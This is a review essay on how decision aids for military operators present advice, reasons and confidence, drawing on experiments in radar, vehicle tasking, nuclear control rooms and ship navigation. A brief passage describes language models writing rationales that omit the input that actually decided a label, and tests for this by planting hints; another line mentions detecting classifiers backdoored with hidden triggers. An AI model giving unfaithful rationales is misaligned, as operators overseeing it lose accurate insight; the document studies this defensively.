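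About half the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw the aid's confidence in its advice. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. Seeing this had no overall effect on accuracy. When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and took longer to decide. Showing confidence helped more in a 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, where low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A pilot who rejected all such advice would usually have been right, whereas a participant in the 2024 experiment who rejected all "somewhat confident" advice would have been wrong 60% of the time.

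How people use an aid's reasons also depends on how reliable they think it is. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. High transparency helped people keep using correct advice and reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but it did not help them reject wrong advice from the more reliable one. The researchers concluded that people may not have looked closely at the reasons when they expected the aid to be right. If that holds for military operators, they will pay less attention to an aid's reasons as the aid improves, and its remaining errors will become harder to catch.

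### Reasons that added nothing

Mercado's participants made each choice from a fixed set of facts. A radar operator often has to gather evidence as a situation develops, so the benefit may not carry over. Patton, Wickens and colleagues tested this with a simplified naval display in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023). Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random. Participants made between 5 and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

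The researchers analysed data from 126 people recruited online. Each did eight trials alone, sixteen with an aid and two more alone. From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship it ranked most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as a statement that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

The highlighting itself helped a great deal. People doing this task alone are right about half the time, and with the aid they were right 75% of the time, although the aid was right 87% of the time. The reasons made no significant difference to any of the main results:

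| With the aid | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the aid, all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Average moves before answering | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Correct on the two trials after the aid was removed | 39% | 50% |

Seeing the aid's reasons raised participants' trust in it from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but they did not follow its advice measurably more often. The reasons might also have taught participants something about the task (last row of the table), but two trials per person are too few to tell.

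Participants seemed to read the reasons, because they paused longer when the first one appeared. Patton and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The reasons mainly described how the ship was behaving, and people who picked the right ship already identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Keeping track of six moving ships may also have left too little working memory to read and use a sentence.

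The reasons were also hard to check. To verify that a ship had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves, Patton's participants would have had to remember all 15. They had only the moves that the aid had already counted, and they remembered them less accurately than the aid did. By contrast, the operator in the airliner example at the start of this section could check the aid's reason against a radio message that the aid did not have.

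### Time and load

Reading reasons takes attention, so one might expect transparency to slow operators down and add to their load. In most of these experiments it did neither:

| Experiment | Decision time with more transparency | Reported load with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | No change | No change |
| RoboLeader (Bhaskara's account) | No change | No change |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Shorter for correct decisions | Lower |
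| Tatasciore and colleagues | Shorter for correct decisions | Slightly lower |
| Patton and colleagues | About 0.6 seconds longer between moves when reasons first appeared | Not measured |

Load probably fell in the 2024 experiment because the fuller display showed the aid's adjusted scores, which participants would otherwise have had to work out themselves. A line of text that explains a suggestion without saving any work might not have the same effect.

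*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people still check an aid that shows its reasoning. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice that was sometimes wrong. They could check the advice with a calculator, but this cost them money. The researchers used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. When the risk was high, participants checked more, reported a higher load and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

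Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change the reported load. It led people to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over risky decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is fair for their task, since people saved effort without becoming less accurate. The trade-off would be worse with an aid whose displayed reasons can be wrong. A calculator provides a check independent of the aid, and an operator who reads the aid's own explanation instead may miss an error that appears in both the advice and the explanation.

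Most participants in these studies also faced fewer demands than an operator in a real headquarters. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft published an experiment in 2023 that included a second task. Greater transparency still improved accuracy without slowing participants or raising their reported load. That is encouraging, but a second laboratory task is much less demanding than a night watch with several radio channels open.

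### Why the reviews disagree

Four reviews of this research reach conclusions that range from fairly positive to doubtful:

- **Bhaskara's defence review** covers five sets of experiments. It concludes that reasons can improve performance, but that adding predictions or uncertainty does not reliably improve it further.
- Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, 53% of them military. They found a promising effect on performance and situation awareness, generally without added load.
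- Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, drew on 81 studies. Patton and colleagues cite this work as showing that reasons typically improve performance, particularly when a person is responding to suggestions.
- Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments and little evidence that transparency is a principle that designers can apply generally.

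The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The main result in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* comes from pooling ten comparable studies, which did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because an average over ten studies with varied results can be too imprecise to settle the question.

The reviewers also chose and combined studies differently. Many papers gave too few statistics to calculate an average effect, so Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for an overall pattern in whether experiments reported improvement, decline or no effect. The weakness of this approach is that a small experiment can miss a real effect, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Rajabiyazdi calculated an average, but only from studies that compared a display with and without one particular type of information.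 This made the comparison cleaner but left out most of the evidence. Both reviews could also be skewed if researchers publish successful experiments more readily than unsuccessful ones, a risk Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed.

"More transparency" also means different things in different experiments. Mercado's middle condition showed the machine's reasons, which were already in the baseline of Stowers's 2016 comparison. The fullest RoboLeader display added the time of a report, while Selkowitz's added uncertainty. The 2024 experiment added reasons and predictions together, so it is unclear which helped. A review that treats all of these as steps from "low" to "high" transparency averages the effects of quite different changes to a screen.

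Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results depended on the task. They were best when people responded to a machine's proposals, or supervised it and stepped in when necessary. When people only monitored the machine, the effects were unclear, partly because few of those experiments gave them a task the researchers could score. This is fairly good news for military decision aids, because their operators usually accept or reject proposals. However, only four of the 17 experiments used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four were about ordinary drivers.

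The strongest evidence that display design matters comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. Operators performed better and found the task less complex when information about the automation appeared next to the components it controlled, along with spoken and visual reports of its activity. In another experiment, an automatic agent ran much of the plant and operators could follow it on separate displays. The displays gave no clear benefit, and operators became worse at detecting problems in the plant, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from it.

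A designer who is adding reasons to one particular radar aid needs to know more than the average effect. If M is the average across k studies, SE its standard error and τ the spread of true effects from one system to another, the range in which the effect for a new system would probably fall is:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies, about 2.3 for ten studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, M is 0.3 standard deviations in favour of transparency, SE is 0.1 and τ is 0.4. The average effect would then lie between about 0.1 and 0.5, so transparency would help on average. But the effect for the next system could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 1.25, so the designer would still have to test the new display with operators, including on tracks that the aid gets wrong.

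## What can a machine-learning or language model explain about its advice?

Most of the experiments above used simulated agents that gave reasons the researchers had prepared. A working decision aid has to generate its own reasons, and how well it can do that depends on how it reaches its advice.

According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the first AI systems reasoned with symbols and logical inference. A rule-based planner of this kind might contain the rule "if a track leaves the airliners' route and does not answer the radio, label it hostile". When the planner applies the rule, it can show the rule to the operator. This explanation is accurate because the rule produced the label, and it also lets the operator see if the rule is a bad one.

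A learned model has no list of rules to show. It is a large formula whose numbers a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented formula for rent:

rent = 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500

Anyone can see that a larger flat costs more. In a second version, area and bedrooms feed into two intermediate quantities, which then determine the rent:

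a = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232

b = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500

rent = 0.2a − 0.4b − 125

Substituting a and b into the last line gives −0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms + 28.6. This formula makes larger flats cheaper, which is absurd, but a reader has to do the algebra to notice. A deep neural network can have millions of intermediate quantities, and its steps do not simplify to one short line. Some learned models, such as small decision trees, remain readable. For most others, designers add a separate method to explain the output.

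### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose the radar aid gives track 12 a score of 0.80 for "hostile" and labels anything above 0.50 as hostile. The track is in fact the airliner diverting with a sick passenger.

| Kind of explanation | What the aid might show | Error it could help the operator catch |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Left route: +0.35. Descending: +0.30. Speed: +0.05." | The score depends heavily on a height reading that the operator knows is poor |
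| Similar examples | Three past tracks that were hostile | The past tracks were much faster, so the comparison is weak |
| Counterfactual | "Would be 'friendly' if still on the airliners' route" | The aid has no information about the diversion |
| Confidence score | "Hostile, 80%" | No particular error, but the label deserves a check |
| Written rationale | "Left its route without radio contact and is descending towards the coast" | The pilot did report the diversion by radio |

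Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. One simple method is to change an input and run the model again. If putting the track back on its route lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.45, leaving the route contributed 0.35. The contributions need not add up to the score, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The same test can also provide a counterfactual. Since 0.45 is below the threshold, staying on the route would have reversed the label.

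Many different changes would usually reverse a label, so the designer has to choose which to show. In an example that Druce and colleagues borrow from a philosopher, some flowers died because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but only the gardener seems relevant. Nobody has yet found a general way to automate that judgement. The model's inputs may also not match the terms people think in. A person might want to know whether a camera would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothes, but the camera's software works with pixels.

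Sometimes a model has no general reason for its advice. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Amidar, where it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. Their method could not produce sensible explanations of its play, and they eventually suspected that the agent was the problem. When they removed enemies or moved the player, the agent's score collapsed, because it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. For a radar aid, counterfactuals that make no sense could likewise be a sign that the model will fail on unfamiliar tracks.

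### Convincing, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the operator, faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and useful if it improves the decision. These qualities can conflict. Suppose most of the hostile tracks in the aid's training data flew at night, and the model learned to treat darkness as a sign of hostility. If the aid explained a night-time "hostile" label with "Descending towards the coast", the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. "It is night: +0.40" would look odd, but it would be faithful and give the operator good reason to doubt the label.

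People can find an explanation convincing even when it is false. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 participants in which Lakkaraju and Bastani distorted an explanation method so that it displayed features that had played no part in the model's decisions. Participants who saw these explanations were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw none, although the model made the same wrong decisions for both groups. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that taught chess concepts and concluded that most explanations increase satisfaction, whether or not they are correct. A survey in which operators praise an aid's explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations help.

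People who understand a model can still get the answer wrong. In a project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw past images chosen to explain why software had or had not detected a collapsed lung. According to slides by DARPA's Matt Turek, they could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. That ability is useful to someone testing the software, but a doctor also needs to know when its answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study with 85 clinical participants, defines an explanation's usefulness as how well it helps people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

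### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. About 80% of the labels with a score of 80% should be correct. Suppose a radar aid uses only two scores and labels 100 tracks, 90 of them correctly:

| Stated confidence | Tracks | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 49 | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 50 | 41 | 82% | 13 points |

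The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tracks. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 13 = 7 points. An operator who reads "95%" expects one error in 20, but the real rate is almost one in five.

A designer can correct the scores by testing the aid on tracks with known answers and displaying 82% in place of 95%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues made this kind of correction in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) because their language model predicted accurately but gave poorly calibrated scores. In the radar case, the corrected scores would direct the operator to the half of the tracks that contains nine of the ten errors.

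Calibration alone would not help the operator decide which tracks to check. An aid that was right about 90% of tracks could display "90%" beside every one and be perfectly calibrated. Calibration also holds only while new tracks resemble the test tracks. If an enemy introduces a new decoy, the aid's accuracy may fall while its scores remain high.

### DARPA's programme

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to create systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Turek lists three strategies: building models that are readable from the start, training neural networks to learn features that people can interpret, and probing a finished model to infer a simpler approximation of it. Developers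 can apply the third to an existing aid without rebuilding it, but the approximation may differ from the model in the case the operator is looking at.

As part of the programme, Druce's team tested explanations with players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could hand one group to an AI. The AI was good in some situations and harmful in others, so players had to learn when to use it. They studied explanations of its choices in replays between games, because explanations during play would have been too complex and reading them would have competed with the task. Players understood the AI better and scored higher after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. A radar crew could similarly study explanations of an aid's advice on recorded tracks before a watch.

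An earlier version of the test was less successful. The game was so complex that the hour available was not enough for players with no AI background to learn what the AI would do.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, and researchers supervised about 1,900 of them. According to Turek, people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The cognitive load of interpreting an explanation could also hurt performance. Some of the programme's methods were more useful to developers than to operators. For example, one tool helped people find classifiers deliberately corrupted with a hidden trigger, and people using it did better than the automated detectors of 2020.

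Turek's summary also states that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Two well-known experiments from the same period give reasons for doubt.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not be the best strategy. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some saw explanations as well. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases, some produced with LIME, a method that makes small changes to a text and fits a simple model to how the output changes. The explanations for the law questions were short written arguments.

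On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, to lower it when the AI was wrong.

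On the book reviews, explaining the recommended answer did improve accuracy when the AI was wrong, by about five percentage points. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and became more careful. This may partly reconcile their results with Turek's summary. An explanation is more likely to help people catch an error if they can already judge the case without the AI.

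*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used designs meant to make them think, which the researchers call cognitive forcing. These participants had to ask for the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

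| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI's errors came from failing to recognise an ingredient, and its explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could have caught the errors by comparing the list with the picture, but few did. The participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment also failed to use visible evidence of the Recommender's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead follow the AI according to their general view of how good it is.

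The experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the harm, because no group saw suggestions without explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the forcing designs that best reduced reliance on wrong advice.

More recent experiments give little reason to change this conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. Written explanations improved accuracy because they made people follow the AI more, not because they made its errors easier to detect. Following the AI more helped because it was right 75% of the time, but would reduce accuracy with a worse AI.

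Some of Mishra's participants also saw separate assessments, one based on the photos and one on the specifications. The researchers made the AI equally accurate whether or not the two agreed, but people followed it more when they saw agreement. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. An operator might similarly take a label more seriously because the radar and a camera both support it. In practice such agreement can be real evidence, but a designer should check how often the aid is right when its sensors agree before drawing attention to their agreement.

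In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' gaze and several people welcomed them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they felt.

### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any label. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and what the model has already written, so reasons that follow the label cannot have produced it. Reasons written before the label can influence it, but so can parts of the prompt that the reasons leave out.

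A tester can look for such omissions by planting a hint, such as a line in the radar log saying that the previous watch considered track 12 hostile. If the model then changes its label from "friendly" to "hostile" but cites only speed and route, its rationale has left out the deciding input. Language models sometimes fail this kind of test, and passing shows only that the model mentioned that particular hint. A tester can also change "descending" to "climbing" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the label stays the same, that step probably had little effect on it.

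Operators are unlikely to find these problems just by reading the explanation. Earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A rationale can still help if it leads the operator to evidence. When an aid quotes a manual, the operator can check whether the passage supports the answer, regardless of how the model reached that answer. One participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reported trusting the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence.

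Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant of this kind for the Brazilian Air Force. Air Force analysts identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance images by comparing them with a long technical manual. The assistant works without an internet connection because analysts are not allowed to send classified images over outside networks. It divides manuals into short passages, finds the 20 closest to a question, reranks them and gives up to five to a language model, which answers with references. A separate model writes descriptions of the diagrams so that the assistant can search the diagrams too.

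The pilot study had four image analysts, two officers and two enlisted personnel. They answered ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas using only the manual. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, in an average of 26.5 minutes. The researchers gave the same questions to three small language models on a laptop, with and without a written justification:

| Model | Correct with justification | Correct with answer only | Seconds per question, with and without justification |
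|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 8 | 8 | 122 and 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) | 8 | 8 | 228 and 142 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 5 | 7 | 44 and 3 |

The assistant scored 8, which equalled only the lowest-scoring analyst, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. The model took the headline time of 7.1 minutes when it gave only answers, and 20.3 minutes when it also gave justifications, which the researchers consider essential for checking its work. Larger models would probably score higher, but a unit working offline can use only models that its own computers can run.

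The researchers suggest that Llama did worse with justifications because an early mistake in its reasoning led it to a wrong answer. That is possible, but the researchers also used a setting that made the models' word choices more random when writing justifications. Llama's scores with and without justifications differed by only two questions, and the other models showed no difference.

The pilot did not test how well the assistant reads images or whether its references supported its answers. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand as high, at 6 out of 7. But none of them used the assistant, so the study cannot show whether it would reduce that demand or improve their reports. The researchers plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant, although part of any improvement could then come from practice.

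## How should an interface present advice and reasons?

Even when a decision aid's reason for its advice is sound, the operator has to find it on the screen, read it and check it before the decision is due. The designer chooses where and when the reason appears and whether the operator has to ask for it. Designers usually judge these choices by usability.

### What usability measures

Usability is how effectively, how efficiently and with how much satisfaction particular people can do a stated task in a stated setting. For a radar screen, effectiveness might be the share of tracks that operators label correctly, and efficiency the seconds they spend on each. Satisfaction is what they think of working with the screen. The definition has to include the task because a screen that works well for ten tracks an hour may be unworkable at ten a minute.

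A common questionnaire, the System Usability Scale (SUS), covers only people's opinions. It has ten statements, half of them favourable and half unfavourable. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used a version with statements such as "I think that I would like to use the Recommender frequently". People rate each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). With f for the rating of a favourable statement and u for that of an unfavourable one:

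score = 2.5 × [sum of f + sum of (4 − u)]

A radar operator who gives every favourable statement a 3 and every unfavourable one a 1 produces a score of 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but the score is not a percentage. The operator could have mislabelled half the tracks and given the same answers, especially since nobody on a real watch tells operators whether each label is right as they enter it.

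People also seem to like displays for reasons other than how well the displays help them decide. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments on choosing between uncrewed vehicles. When the aid displayed its reasons, people rated it more usable and accepted more of its correct advice, but they did not reject more of its wrong advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately. More information raised usability ratings, but it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Low ratings can also mislead, as with the unpopular but effective designs in Buçinca's experiment on meals.

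### What each arrangement costs

The designer of almost any screen has to choose whether reasons appear beside the object or in a separate panel, whether they are always visible or shown only on request, and whether advice comes before or after the operator's own judgment. The table lists the expected drawbacks of each option for the radar operator.

| Arrangement | Gaze | Memory | Time | Interruption |
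|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the track | Stays on the map, though text may cover other tracks | Little to remember | Reading | Changing text can distract |
| Separate panel | Leaves the map | The operator carries the track's details across | Reading and looking back and forth | Other tracks can change unseen |
| Always visible | More text to look past | Little to remember | Some reading for every track | New text can draw the eye |
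| On request | Undisturbed until the operator asks | The operator must remember to ask | An extra action | The operator picks the moment |
| Advice first | Goes to whatever the advice points at | Little to remember | One judgment | Advice can cut across the operator's own reasoning |
| Own judgment first | Covers the evidence before the advice | The operator must recall why they disagreed | Two judgments | Late advice pulls the operator back from the next track |

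The evidence is mixed on how large these burdens are. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments. In one, people looked at the display for longer when it showed more information, and in another they did not. In a third, people supervising a robot reported more physical demand when it explained itself, and the experimenters thought this was because participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

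### Beside the object or in a separate panel

The nuclear control-room experiments mentioned earlier are the best evidence on placement. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports all three, which were run in a simulator of a complete power plant. In the first two, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant and included controllers as well as interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Besides the messages next to each component and the spoken reports, the new design showed further detail on dedicated displays.

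According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with the new design responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and completed more of their procedures. In the second experiment, operators rated their own situation awareness higher when the spoken reports covered what had failed and why, but not when the reports left out the cause.

In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out procedures for the whole plant, including a start-up from cold. Two extra displays listed its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. Crews with these displays detected fewer problems and checked plant information less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may have struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once.

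We can't tell whether the separate panel caused that result, because the third experiment differed from the others in both its kind of automation and its layout. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves warn about the difference in automation. A cleaner test would keep the agent and move its messages next to the pumps and valves it was operating. The component designs also had some dedicated displays, so the results do not rule out a separate panel for detail.

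An aid that labels one track at a time resembles the component automation more than the plant-wide agent, which is a reason to put its explanations beside the track. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft move, whereas a pump has a fixed place on the display and a designer can reserve space next to it. Text beside two aircraft will overlap when they fly close together, which may be when the operator most needs to read it. Nuclear crews also work with one plant that they know thoroughly, while military operators may face opponents who are trying to deceive them.

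### Always visible or on request

People might read reasons more carefully when they ask for them, because they have decided the reasons are worth having. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students and then another 88. Each student completed 150 missions. In 50 of them, students could choose to open the aid's reasons. In the other 100, the display either always included the reasons or never did. The aid was right 80% of the time.

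Students opened the reasons on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although opening them caused no delay and little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 students never opened them and 12 always did. Letting students choose whether to see the reasons did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, students also reported a higher load when they had this choice, perhaps because deciding whether to look is a small task.

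Students in the first experiment tended to open the reasons for missions they had rated as harder. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they opened the reasons and 3.9 for the rest. They did not open the reasons significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. This is a problem for a military aid that shows reasons only on request, because the aid may be wrong about a track that looks easy, and an operator who sees no difficulty will have no cause to ask.

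Keeping the reasons always visible was not clearly better in these two experiments either. But across the group's pooled experiments, it shortened decision times and reduced reported load. A designer with room for one short reason should probably keep it visible and put only the supporting detail behind a click.

The operator should be able to see that the automation is acting, whatever else the designer puts behind a click. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines the Boeing 737 MAX accidents from this point of view. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that its developers had designed to stay invisible to pilots.

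### Before or after the operator's own judgment

An operator who labels a track before seeing the aid's label gives an independent opinion. Suppose the operator labels 80 of 100 tracks correctly, the aid labels 90 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be right on 72 tracks and both wrong on 2, so they would agree on 74. The 26 disagreements would include 8 of the aid's 10 errors. The operator could then concentrate on those 26 tracks, and would beat the aid by settling more than 18 of them correctly.

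In practice, the operator and the aid would make some of the same errors, because a poor radar return is hard for both to classify. Fewer of the aid's errors would therefore show up as disagreements. If the operator sees the aid's label first, agreement is even weaker evidence that the label is correct, because seeing it may have caused the operator to agree.

There is little direct evidence on whether an interface should delay its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs, including one that asked people to decide before seeing the advice. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not make people noticeably more accurate overall. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students had six seconds to study each mission before any advice appeared, but they could not reach a decision in that time because the vehicles' scores were blank. Unlike in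 earlier experiments, the aid's reasons did not help students tell its right advice from its wrong advice. The researchers think the preview may have weakened the benefit. However, they had also mixed displays with and without reasons from one mission to the next, so the preview may not be responsible.

An operator who judges each track before seeing the aid's advice has to look again at any track on which they disagree. There may be time for that on a quiet watch, and judging first keeps the operator in practice. It is harder to justify for a track that will reach the coast in four minutes.

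### What navigators gained and lost

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested displays for a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then refined the displays in workshops with five, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the study. Slides by van de Merwe (2023) divide the information into detected objects, the risk they pose, planned actions and their execution.

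In the experiment, 34 navigators interpreted what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations, which varied in traffic complexity and in which of four displays was used. The displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

Navigators understood the situation better with the fuller displays and did not report a higher load. They took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their load and slowed them down whichever display they had, but the fuller displays cancelled out its effect on how well they understood the system's reasoning.

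The students who chose between vehicles usually decided faster when they could see the reasons, probably because the display saved them calculations. The ship display may mostly have given navigators more information to take in.

The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the results do not show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason for caution, because added layers of information did not improve every part of situation awareness and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. Participants preferred information that helped them anticipate what would happen next.

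Merchant ships also move slowly, follow shared rules and seldom hide what they are. In air defence, a radar operator may have minutes or less to decide, and an enemy aircraft may imitate an airliner. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying their results where time is critical.

### Cues that depend on where the operator looks

An interface can also draw attention to something only if the operator hasn't noticed it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a test of this in a simulated command centre. Each participant protected a convoy by directing three simulated operators of uncrewed aircraft, using three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table. An eye-tracker recorded the participant's gaze on the main map display.

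If the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft or the convoy entering a missile's range, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. These cues contained no recommendations or reasons. They appeared just above a timeline that people consulted often, on the principle that information should be close to whatever the operator will use it with.

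The participants were 25 volunteers from officer training, a student veterans' association and a university cadet corps, with an average age of 22. Each did one run with the cues and one without, though the researchers lost two of the runs with cues because they could not calibrate the eye-tracker. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), completion time (35%) and late strikes (15%).

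Average scores were higher with the cues. People who did the run without cues first scored much higher with them, while those who had the cues first showed no significant difference. Practice probably explains part of this. If the cues add T points and practice adds P, scores with cues should exceed scores without them by T + P in the first group and by T − P in the second. A large difference in the first group and one near zero in the second imply that T and P are about equal, so the cues would account for roughly half of the first group's gain. That estimate assumes practice helps equally in either order, and a study of 25 people is too small to establish that. Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment in which each person uses only one version.

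The other measures add little evidence. The researchers interrupted participants twice during each run with another task. When participants returned to a complex decision, they took a median of 7 seconds to act with the cues and 11 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the cues, participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar. This was one of two significant differences in 16 comparisons of gaze, and chance alone would produce about one. Jei and colleagues claim in their abstract that longer and more frequent looks at critical areas were associated with worse performance, but they report no test of this.

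No participant complained that the cues were annoying, a common objection to blinking displays in earlier research. This is weak evidence that the cues don't annoy people, because 88% of participants said they had not noticed them and none of the seven planned interview questions asked about annoyance. It is unclear how unnoticed cues would have helped. The researchers suggest that people may have used them unconsciously, and say this needs more study.

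### A screen for track 12

Take track 12 again, the diverting airliner that the aid scores at 0.80 for "hostile", against a threshold of 0.50. One possible screen would present the advice like this:

| What appears | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile?" beside the track | At once | Four minutes from the coast leaves little time for two judgments |
| "Left airliners' route" | At once | It contributes most to the score, and the operator can compare it with the radio |
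| "Coast in 4 min" | At once | It tells the operator how long there is to check |
| "Height poor, may be level" | At once, for this track | Level flight would change the label |
| Speed, height history and similar past tracks | On request, at the edge of the map | They support a longer check but would clutter the map |

This screen shows uncertainty in the line about height. Descending contributed 0.30 to the score. Without it, the score would be 0.50, which is no longer above the threshold. The aid can run this test and display the warning only when a doubtful reading could reverse the label, so the operator does not see a warning on every track.

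The screen leaves out a confidence score such as "80%". The operator cannot tell from the score what to check, and it may not match how often the aid is right. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside the advice in its ship-steering experiments. If trials showed that most of the aid's errors came with low scores, it would be worth testing a simple "check" label on low-scoring advice.

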